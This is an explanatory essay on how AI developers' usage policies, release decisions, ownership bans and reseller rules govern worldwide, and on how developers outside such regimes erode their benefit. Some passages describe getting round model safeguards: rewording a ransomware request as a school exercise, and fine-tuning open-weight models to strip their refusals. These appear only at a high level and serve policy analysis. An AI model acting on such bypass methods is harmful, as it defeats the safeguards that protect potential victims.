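# Transnational private governance and the worldwide reach of company AI policies

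## How a company's rules can apply worldwide when national law does not

In transnational private governance, companies or non-governmental bodies, instead of states, make and enforce rules across borders. Older examples include the labels that certify timber from well-managed forests and the rules that Visa and Mastercard impose on shops that take their cards. Artificial intelligence developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do something similar when they write terms on what customers may do with their models, decide who gets a model and when, and publish plans for handling severe risks. These choices take effect in nearly every country where the developer has customers, usually without a vote by any government there.

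States have trouble applying their laws abroad, while a company that runs its models on its own servers has much less trouble applying its rules there. All sides accept this, but they disagree about what that worldwide reach is worth, given that not every developer takes part. Some think company rules fill a gap in the law. Others think developers who ignore the rules will serve the customers whom the rules turn away. Still others think companies are the wrong authority for the whole world, no matter which developers join.

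### Why law mostly stops at the border

In law, jurisdiction means a state's lawful power to make and enforce rules. In *Jurisdiction of States*, an entry in an encyclopedia of international law, Oxman (2007) distinguishes the power to make rules from the power of courts to judge breaches of them and the power to impose consequences by force, such as arrest or the seizure of property. Each power has different limits. A state may make rules for everyone and everything in its territory, and for its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are. For example, it may tax a citizen who lives abroad, but it needs the other state's consent to send officers there to collect the tax.

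A state's laws can reach beyond its own territory and nationals. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, France objected, and the Permanent Court of International Justice held that no rule of international law forbade the prosecution. The case supports the effects doctrine, under which a state may apply its law to conduct abroad that causes injury at home. But Turkey could try the officer only because the *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the authorities arrested him.

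The effects doctrine is awkward to apply to electronic communications. Oxman writes that most of the controversy concerns economic effects, since activity in one state may have effects in many, and the same is true of speech. Material on the internet potentially affects every state, so if each state applied its own law to all of it, each would suppress things that others permit. Enforcement is also difficult. A parliament can forbid a foreign developer to do something, but its country's courts can do little to enforce the ban if the company has no staff, money or customers there.

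### How a state's law gets abroad anyway

States can regulate companies abroad, most often by attaching conditions to market access. Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the law applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the system's output there. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can fine providers of the most advanced models up to 3% of global annual turnover, demand access to a model for testing, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The EU can enforce these rules without inspectors in California as long as the company wants to keep selling in Europe.

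Export controls apply to goods and technology that leave a state's territory or that its nationals supply. The exporter needs a licence, which the government can refuse or grant with conditions on who may receive the goods and where they may go next. The United States has required licences since 2022 for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it also requires them for some chips made in other countries with American technology.

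A company can also choose to carry a state's rule abroad. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's institutions. A manufacturer that wants to sell in Europe has to meet European rules on, say, chemicals in toys. Because a second, laxer production line for other markets would cost money, it often makes one product to the European standard and sells it everywhere. According to Bradford, EU rules are why McDonald's Happy Meals in the United States no longer include soft-plastic toys. The idea extends an older observation that manufacturers sometimes apply California's strict consumer and environmental standards to everything they sell in the United States.

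The Brussels effect requires a regulating state with a large home market, the administrative capacity to write and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. The state must regulate something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. The company must also find it impossible or uneconomic, for legal, technical or commercial reasons, to keep different standards in different places. Bradford argues that under these conditions the stricter regulator's rules prevail without treaties or threats. Sometimes exporters who already comply then lobby their own governments to bind domestic competitors who do not. Bradford calls firms' voluntary adoption the *de facto* effect and legislators' later copying the *de jure* effect. Greenleaf, an independent scholar, complains in *EU AI Act: Will there be Brussels effect(s)?* that people also use the phrase loosely for laws that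 explicitly apply abroad. The AI Act's scope clause is an example. A firm shows the *de facto* effect when it gives customers in Brazil a product built to the AI Act's requirements without being obliged to.

Whether AI meets the last of Bradford's conditions is uncertain. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, worked from the Commission's draft, well before the final Act. Building both a compliant and a non-compliant version of an AI system can mean splitting development early and then maintaining two sets of software, and they expected this cost to lead companies to favour a single version of some products. They thought this likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but not for credit scoring, because its markets tend to be regional.

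Evidence that the EU AI Act changes what companies do outside Europe is mixed. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reported a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, in which 47% of the firms that cited the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. Citing a law does not show that a firm has changed its products, however, and the analysis itself calls the effect "not yet broad-based". The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes American firms that met earlier European digital rules by redesigning only their EU-facing services. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* tracks AI products that reached Europe late or never, and connects many of the delays with data protection rules. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had held products back, but its data cover a period when the Commission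 could not yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### Rules without a legislature

Private governance can begin with a company, a campaign group or a committee of both, whereas market conditions, export licences and the Brussels effect all begin with something a state has enacted. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, trace its growth to the failure of treaties and intergovernmental organisations to regulate international business adequately. Most of the new schemes dealt with labour conditions, human rights or the environment. They note that private actors ran the schemes, with states in a modest and mostly indirect role, and that the standards were voluntary, since neither a firm nor a charity can pass a binding law. The schemes could still write rules, promote them, monitor conduct, judge compliance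 and impose sanctions, which is most of what a regulator does.

Abbott and Snidal also distinguish between two kinds of voluntary standard. Some solve a coordination problem. A bolt maker, for example, wants to use the same thread as everyone else, and once a common size exists, no one gains by departing from it. The schemes that interest Abbott and Snidal deal with a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better if all complied, but each does better by breaking the rule, whatever the others do. A factory that pays for cleaner production bears the cost alone but shares the cleaner river with its rivals. Standards of this second kind are not self-enforcing, which is why the number of participants matters so much.

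Abbott and Snidal place each scheme inside a "governance triangle" whose corners stand for states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The nearer a scheme lies to a corner, the more influence that group has over it. Gorwa (2019) gives examples in *The platform governance triangle*. Germany's Blue Angel eco-label of 1978 lies near the state corner. The clothing company Gap's programme for its own supply chain and the timber industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative lie near the firm corner. The Sullivan principles, a civil society code from the years of the apartheid boycott, lie near the NGO corner. Some schemes lie between corners, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which NGOs and firms govern together, and the UN Global Compact, which states largely ran with some involvement of firms. The Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds, in which all three groups take part, lies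 in the middle. The placements are rough, as Abbott and Snidal admit, and a single point can hide much disagreement within each group.

Gorwa used the triangle to map the rules that social media platforms apply to what people post, and put Facebook's oversight body in the firm corner. An AI company's usage policy belongs there too. The safety commitments that AI developers made at a 2024 government summit in Seoul lie on the edge between firms and states.

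### What an AI company can enforce

An AI company governs mainly through three instruments, and it enforces each of them differently.

A usage policy is the set of contract terms that say what customers may and may not do with a company's models. Anyone who opens an account accepts it, and breaking it gives the company grounds to end the service. Because a contract does not stop anyone from typing a forbidden question, developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate filters on its inputs and outputs, and keep records that link requests to accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon document for the models they host, and found all of these in commercial use. OpenAI, for instance, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic's policy provides for slowing, then suspending, then terminating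 a customer's access. Since the company can enforce its rules by refusing requests or ending the service, it need not go to court in the customer's country.

Release decisions determine whether a model comes out at all, who may use it, and in what form. They are the simplest of the three to enforce, because the company can withhold the model. It can also release a model in stages. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces the examples in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which include giving access first to vetted users, widening it with experience, and not offering the model's parameters for download initially. Google's cloud service already requires customers to give explicit consent before they can use designated advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Release can also differ by country, and OpenAI lists the places from which people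 may use its service.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted such plans before the Seoul summit, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts, and the companies that signed there promised to write their own. Unlike a usage policy, which binds customers, a framework binds the developer. Its main sanction is self-imposed, since the developer withholds a model if tests find a danger that the safeguards do not cover. Customers cannot enforce this, but in the EU the Commission now can to a limited extent. The AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can demand further measures if it finds theirs inadequate.

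### Closed and open-weight models

Most of these safeguards depend on the model being closed, meaning that it stays on a server controlled by the developer or a partner. Every customer request passes through the same checkpoint, so the company can change a filter and have it apply in every country within hours. If a dangerous use comes to light after release, the company can tighten the filter, close accounts or take the model down.

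The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download and run it. The licence may forbid the same uses that a closed model's terms forbid, but the developer sees no requests, has no account to close, and cannot recall a copy. The only safeguard in a downloaded copy is the model's trained tendency to refuse, and a user can remove it by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it a little further on new examples. Ansari therefore rates output filtering as ready for use against ordinary customers of a hosted service but inadequate against a moderately or highly capable person who fine-tunes the model.

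Ansari's ratings are based on companies' documentation as of 22 May 2026, so they show that a control exists but give little indication of how often it catches what it should. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can add its own filters and close accounts. Those controls survive fine-tuning because they are outside the model. The developer, however, loses nearly all power over downloaded copies once it decides to publish the weights, so withholding or delaying them is the only measure that works equally well everywhere.

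### The same request from two countries

Suppose two people want ransomware to use against strangers. One lives in France, where it is an offence to possess or supply a program designed for such attacks without a legitimate reason. The other lives in a country whose criminal code does not cover malicious software.

Suppose two people in countries with different laws open accounts with the same closed model, accept the same usage policy, and make the same request for code that the policy forbids. The request travels to the company's servers, where the model will probably refuse it. If one of them rewords it as a school exercise and the model starts to write the code, a filter on the output may still stop the answer. The company logs each attempt under the user's account and may suspend both accounts after several attempts. Clever wording might get past all of these controls, but it would do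 so in either country. Neither government has acted, and the difference between their laws has not affected the result.

Suppose both people now download an open-weight model, whose licence also prohibits malicious software, and run it offline. If the model refuses to write the program, each can fine-tune it, or find a copy that someone else has already altered, and get the program that way. The developer does not find out, and even if it did, it could do little except sue a stranger in a foreign court for breach of the licence. The person in Lyon has committed a crime, and the French police can act if they learn of it. The other person has broken no law at home, though that may change if the program reaches a victim.

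## The case for relying on worldwide company policies

Supporters of relying on company policies value them because a single refusal can apply worldwide without a new law or treaty. Dangerous uses of AI are possible in every country, but only some countries have laws against them. On this view, an imperfect rule that already covers the most capable models everywhere does more good than a better law that covers one region several years later.

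Some of the clearest support comes from scholars who would rather have democratically made law. In *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2024) examined the terms and conditions (T&C) of 13 generative AI services as they stood in early 2023. They call the companies' rule-making "self-preferencing", but write that across the globe, until new laws take effect, "T&C may be the most pertinent form of governance out there". They reason that legislatures move slowly, and that even after a law passes, regulators and courts need time to interpret and enforce it. In the United States, home of most of the models, the only binding federal measure in early 2024 was an executive order that covered only public agencies.

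Their claim now holds better in some countries than in others. Since August 2023, China has required developers to get a regulator's approval before offering generative AI to the public, and the European Commission can now fine the most advanced developers. In a country with no comparable law, the developer's terms may still be the only rules written for its models.

Developers present the case as a matter of duty. When Anthropic tightened its rules on foreign customers in September 2025, it wrote in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that "Responsible AI companies can and should take decisive action" to make AI serve American and allied interests and democratic values. OpenAI is more modest and tells customers in its *Usage policies* (2026) that its rules "are no substitute for legal requirements". Neither company asks governments to stay out, and Anthropic's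 announcement also calls for strong export controls. Governments acted on similar reasoning in Seoul in 2024, when they accepted written promises from developers without waiting for a treaty.

### What the contract reaches, and how fast it changes

Anthropic's rules reach customers through a chain of contracts. Under its *Commercial terms*, a business may use the service only if it complies with the usage policy and a separate policy on supported countries. The *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's models, including people who reach them through a cloud company, an authorised reseller or another firm's app. Anthropic treats anyone under 18 as a minor "regardless of jurisdiction". Customers must also follow local law where it is stricter, so the policy works as a worldwide minimum.

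In some places that minimum is higher than the law requires. Suppose a lender in a country with no AI legislation uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to recommend which loan applications to reject. Anthropic requires the lender to have a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation review it, and to tell the applicant that AI played a part. Similar requirements apply to medical diagnosis, hiring, tenancy decisions and asylum cases.

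The example also shows that company rules are only partly built into the product. Anthropic can block a request for ransomware, but it cannot see whether a loan officer read the recommendation before rejecting the applicant. For conduct outside the model's traffic, a usage policy is an ordinary contract, and the company depends on complaints, audits or luck to find a breach.

Speed is a stronger argument for relying on company policies. Anthropic published its latest policy revision on 8 October 2026 and put it into force five weeks later, on 12 November. OpenAI published its own on 21 October and put it into force 30 days later, on 20 November. The European Parliament approved the EU AI Act in the spring of 2024, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

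Companies can also revise their policies in response to recent misuse. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic's existing rules against this were spread across several headings, so it gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns. The section now covers planting misleading web pages for search engines and AI systems to draw on, a practice that hardly any legislature has considered.

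A company can relax a worldwide rule just as quickly. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* replaced a broad restriction on political content with narrower bans, including one on voter and campaign targeting. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that since 12 November 2026 campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. Anthropic still forbids deceiving or intimidating voters, but one company has changed the targeting rules twice for election campaigns in many countries.

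### Project Glasswing and the choice of who gets a model

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access worldwide to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that they could secure their software.

Anthropic enforces the restriction by deciding which organisations get an account. This also deals with a weakness in filters, since someone who wants to repair a flaw in a program may send the same code and question as someone who wants to exploit it. Anthropic's usage policy allows security research only with the system owner's authorisation, but a model usually sees just the code and the user's claim to have permission. Because the company chooses its customers in advance, it no longer has to judge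 every request by its wording, which an attacker can change.

Glasswing also suits the gap-filling argument because its benefits can spread beyond the participants, whereas certifying one forest does much less for neighboring forests. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in a widely used program, users in countries with no part in the scheme get the repair with their next update.

Outside evidence supports part of Anthropic's reason for caution. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public record in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model brought a practical gain in finding flaws. The seven months are measured against the trend, so the model's lead over its nearest rival might be shorter or longer.

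Anthropic withheld models of this class from the public only briefly. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its announcement, says that it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Customers with legitimate security work can now apply to a verification programme for adjusted safeguards. This is a more graduated form of the same idea, in which the company checks the person as well as the request. However, a US government directive in June 2026 showed that a developer does not always have final control over its own release.

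### The ban that follows ownership

Anthropic had long refused to serve certain countries, including China, but companies there could get around this by opening an account through a subsidiary registered elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route by barring any organisation whose owners place it under the control of a country or region it does not serve, wherever the organisation operates. The ban includes firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China and reported that the rule took effect immediately.

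Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Munich. The Shanghai company's indirect stake in the Munich firm is only 48%, but it controls the firm because it can outvote the other owners at each level. Anthropic's ban covers control, including majority ownership, so under that wording the Munich firm is ineligible too. The firm may have broken no German law, and no German authority had to take part in excluding it.

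Anthropic gave several reasons for barring Chinese-controlled companies. Governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and the companies may be unable to resist even when they operate abroad. The companies might also build applications for hostile militaries, or use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and then compete with companies based in the United States and allied countries. Both safety and commercial advantage favor the ban, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The ban also cost Anthropic money, however. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions. According to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, the lawyer Nicholas Cook called it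 the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major American AI company.

Under the policy in force since 12 November 2026, Anthropic excludes a business if it is incorporated or has its headquarters in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there control it or own a majority of it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The 2025 announcement had mentioned only companies as majority owners. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), published by the business daily Kommersant, reports that the block on Russian-controlled organisations covers Claude's website, direct software connections, and access through cloud platforms.

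To enforce the rule, Anthropic has to identify its customers, which it does unevenly. It began identity checks in April 2026 and may ask for a government document and a selfie, for instance after someone connects from an unsupported region or resells access without permission. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected users' reports of the checks. One user passed a review on 31 October, then faced another on 12 November and lost the account. Others said they kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports. The rule depends on where people are and who owns a company, so a passport is weak evidence either way. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders cannot estimate how many barred firms still get through or how many eligible customers it has shut out by mistake.

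### OpenAI's screening of resellers

A company that enforces its rules by closing accounts needs each account to belong to an identifiable customer. Resellers break this link between account and customer. A model router passes a customer's request to one of several developers' models, and an AI gateway gives a customer's software a single connection to many models. The developer may see only the reseller's account, shared by thousands of people it can't identify. If it gets one of them removed, that person can sign up with another reseller.

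Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required any service that gives other people direct access to its models to get its approval first. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that using a model for an app's own features does not require this approval, although the rest of OpenAI's policy still applies. An approved reseller must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and act on what it finds. It must also align its enforcement with that of other services, so that, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu describes in *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a user banned by one reseller should not be able to continue at another.

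Huxiu gives the fullest account of the resale trade that OpenAI wants to control. Some resellers in China buy or assemble pools of cheap accounts and sell access at 5% to 30% of the official price. Buyers do not always get what they pay for. In one audit that Huxiu cites, 45.83% of tests to confirm a model's identity failed, and performance was up to 47.21% below the official service. One reseller, b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, has more than two million users and lets customers log in with a blockchain identity and pay anonymously. Since OpenAI now expects resellers to investigate misuse, b.ai will have to overhaul its business or stop offering OpenAI's models.

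OpenAI has a financial interest in this, since the account pools undercut its prices. Huxiu argues that OpenAI could have tried to wipe the resellers out, but chose to license them because they reach customers it cannot easily serve and can watch for attempts at distillation. The screening may also protect large, compliant resellers such as OpenRouter from smaller competitors. People who favour company governance can accept all of this, because a firm that loses money when people evade its rules has a reason to keep enforcing them after public attention has moved on. But the same motive works against enforcing rules that cost the company money and protect only outsiders.

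### Where the developers' rules agree

If every developer wrote different rules, customers could choose the most lenient developer, and company policies would vary much as national laws do. But the main American policies overlap a good deal. Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules on training other models with their outputs, on the protection of minors and on human review of high-stakes decisions. Both also have separate provisions for government work. Anthropic, for example, may write contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers.

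Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on access. Anthropic considers who owns a customer, including through other companies, while OpenAI's new rule concerns intermediary services between OpenAI and the user. On resale, Anthropic prohibits providing access by unauthorised means, including through services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. OpenAI has set up an approval procedure and told partners its requirements.

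The 2023 sample suggests that some convergence happens without coordination. It included American services such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, as well as Baidu's ERNIE from China and a Russian image app. Edwards and colleagues found much the same clauses whatever a provider's size or home country, and the Russian app even cited an American copyright statute. They think large companies adapted their existing international terms, while small ones copied the familiar style of social media. But the study concentrated on copyright and data protection, and the clauses that matched most closely gave users ownership of what the model produced while leaving them with the legal risk. The study is weaker evidence that developers will converge on rules that burden them. Two services, South Korea's CLOVA Studio and the translation service DeepL, had no apparent enforcement procedure.

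### What the case assumes

Company rules can fill the gap only if the companies that have and enforce them control enough of the relevant capability. How much is enough depends on the harm. Someone writing spam does not need the best model, so strict policies at three leading companies will barely slow them down. Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software is much harder, and as long as only a few closed models can do it, the companies that run them can decide who gets help.

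The three cases depend on this assumption in different ways. Anthropic's ownership ban matters to a barred firm to the extent that the firm lacks a good substitute for Claude, though the ban can still make distillation harder when substitutes exist. OpenAI's screening blocks an indirect route to OpenAI's own models, so its value for safety depends on what those models can do that others cannot. Glasswing needs only a temporary lead, provided that defenders use the time, because attackers who later get an equally strong model cannot exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed.

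Defenders may not be able to fix flaws fast enough. In a report on Anthropic's dashboard of software vulnerabilities, EconoTimes describes a separate ledger of 7,349 entries, of which 5,087 were marked as disclosed and 217 as fixed as of 2 November 2026. The figures do not show which flaws came from Glasswing, or how many repairs were under way. If they are typical, though, most known flaws would still be open at the end of a head start of a few months. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only some months.

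## The case that developers outside the regime cancel the benefit

Voluntary safety regimes are sets of safety commitments that AI developers choose to join, and they bind only the developers that do. If OpenAI refuses a request because of such a commitment, the person can take the same request to a developer that hasn't made it. Critics think that one capable developer outside the regime is enough to reduce a refusal to a small inconvenience, and that this defeats the regime's purpose.

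A developer outside the regime can cancel the regime's benefit by publishing its model's weights, even if it does not welcome criminals, because users can then remove the safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already done this to thousands of open-weight models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that removing the safeguards takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes.

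The altered model may be nearly as useful as the one that refused. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

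The company that refused has lost a customer to a rival. Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them" and that a company with a stricter standard than its competitors falls behind them.

### Opposite conclusions from the same objection

Some people conclude that restraint is pointless. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Anthropic goes further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that restraint by one developer can do harm. If it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the company writes, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief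 science officer, gave much the same reason for dropping unilateral commitments, which he said made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Both arguments are about pausing development, which could make a company lose its place among the leaders. A developer that blocks requests for ransomware loses a few customers but none of its research. The claim that restraint sets a developer back therefore applies only weakly to most of the rules in a usage policy, though the claim that restraint is pointless still applies.

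Others start from the same objection and conclude that only binding rules will work. OpenAI says no company can meet the challenge alone and asks the US Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would use access to advanced models and markets to make countries and companies comply.

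National laws also leave some developers outside their reach. Fauchet thinks that American guardrails would be "symbolic at best" if China and Europe followed different rules or none. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects researchers' reasons for preferring agreements between states: AI harms cross borders, competing states may neglect safety, and checking compliance requires cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

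A treaty that binds its members may still not solve the problem, because countries can stay out and members can break it. Anomaly (2009), a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, describes Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set limits for only 38 rich countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly adds that Montreal was also easier to join because cheap substitutes for the chemicals existed.

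Like the Montreal Protocol, Altman's forum would put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. That threat would work on countries that need American models, but much less on China, which has its own. A binding rule would also need controls that work on an unwilling developer or host, and Ansari rated none of the twenty mechanisms in the survey adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

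In its policy, Anthropic will not promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry while rivals ignore them, but it says the best way to put them into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. It also lists commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. These conditional promises reassure willing rivals that they will not be alone, but put no pressure on those that are unwilling. Williams and Freund accept in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the problem is real, but argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation.

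### How the damage depends on the kind of harm

A public good is something nobody can be excluded from using, and one person's use leaves no less for others, as with clean air. Protection from dangerous AI is partly a public good, and Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies may spend too little on it, much as a factory may leave its rivals to clean a shared river.

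How much one such free rider matters depends on how separate efforts combine. In the standard theory, they add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes two other possibilities, in which the amount everyone gets equals either the smallest contribution or the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on everyone's work, the total effort counts. If the enemy can climb over the lowest point of the wall, only the least effort counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest one counts.

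Climate change is a total-effort problem. Barrett's account in Resources explains that greenhouse gas buildup depends on total emissions, so a country that cuts its own emissions helps a little whatever others do. Using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent is a similar problem. Each image hurts a particular person, so a developer that prevents 10,000 of them spares those victims even if another developer's model produces a million.

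Partial participation in a total-effort problem can still fail through leakage. Barrett warns that if only a few countries limit emissions, heavy industry is likely to move its production elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues call it "regulatory flight" when developers move to places with lighter rules. For a usage policy, the equivalent is displacement, in which a blocked user moves to a provider without the rule.

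Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease might still exist. Preventing a catastrophic misuse of AI, such as the design of a pathogen that causes a pandemic, also depends on the weakest link. If one model supplies the help that an attacker lacks, refusals by all the others achieve nothing. But only models good enough to supply that help count as links, so there may be very few at first and more as other developers catch up.

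Varian's model formalizes the case against acting alone. In a weakest-link problem, the participant who gains least from safety relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, and no one else gains by doing more. When participants' costs differ, adding participants makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is likely to include someone with higher costs.

Hirshleifer was more hopeful about the same weakest-link structure. He argued that free riding should be milder than in the standard case, because a participant who shirks immediately lowers its own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with people who contributed in sequence, and found the least free riding where the lowest contribution determined the outcome. This is encouraging for developers who fear the same catastrophe, but less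 reassuring about an outsider that doubts the danger, or that has already published its weights and cannot restrict them.

An asteroid heading for Earth would be a best-shot problem, since one country could deflect it for everyone. Defending shared software is partly like this, because a repair that starts with one developer's model, as under Project Glasswing, also protects people who use an outsider's models, and outsiders cannot cancel that benefit. The difficulty is finding someone to pay for the work. Hirshleifer found that free riding is worst in best-shot problems, where each participant hopes that another will do the job. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some safety research is also a best-shot problem, because one group's breakthrough can serve everyone.

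Many problems mix these types. Finding a software flaw may need only one capable team, but every organisation that runs the program must install the fix, and an attacker may need only one computer without it.

### How much a partial rule prevents

For harms that add up, a short formula shows how far outsiders reduce the benefit:

share of harm prevented = c × b × (1 − d × s)

Here c is coverage, the share of AI capability or use that falls under the regime, which in this calculation means the share of harmful attempts that begin with a covered model. Developers block a share b of those attempts, and a share d of the blocked users move to an outsider. Their success with the outsider relative to the covered model is s, so a value of 1 means that the outsider's model serves them equally well.

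Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts, each of which would succeed if no developer had a rule. With c = 0.7, covered models receive 700 of them, and with b = 0.9 their developers block 630. If d = 0.5, users retry 315 of the blocked attempts with an outsider, and if s = 0.6, 189 of those succeed. The rule prevents 630 − 189 = 441 harms, or 44.1% of the total. The other 559 are the 300 attempts that started with outsiders, the 70 that got past the covered developers' controls, and the 189 that were blocked but then succeeded with an outsider.

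The next table keeps c and b the same and changes only what happens after a refusal.

| Share who move (d) | Relative success with the outsider (s) | Harms prevented per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 554 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 441 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 315 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 252 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 120 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −50 |

The benefit disappears only when d × s reaches 1. If the outsider's model is no better than the covered one, that requires every blocked user to move and succeed. Critics therefore need to show more than that a refused user can go elsewhere.

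Blocked users may not all move to developers outside the regime, even when moving is easy. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, observe that companies seem to evade new regulation relatively rarely, even when they sell digital services and could easily shift their operations abroad. This is only an analogy, since a person who wants to make abusive images has no large business for a regulator to act against. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced users.

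This also means that average values can mislead, because the people who would do the most damage are probably more persistent and more skilled than the average blocked user. If they account for most of the harm, the calculation should use their values of d and s, and the row with 0.9 for both may be more accurate than the row with 441 prevented.

The last row of the table shows that a rule can make things worse if blocked users move to a model that serves them better than the covered one would have, perhaps because someone has fine-tuned it for the purpose. The formula also omits the information lost when a user moves to a downloaded model and no longer appears in the covered developer's logs. Gomes expects restrictions on open-weight models to push activity into less supervised places in this way, and argues that supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access through monitored cloud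 services, would keep more of that activity visible. The same reasoning supports verification programmes like Anthropic's for security work, because a refused researcher may move to an unmonitored model.

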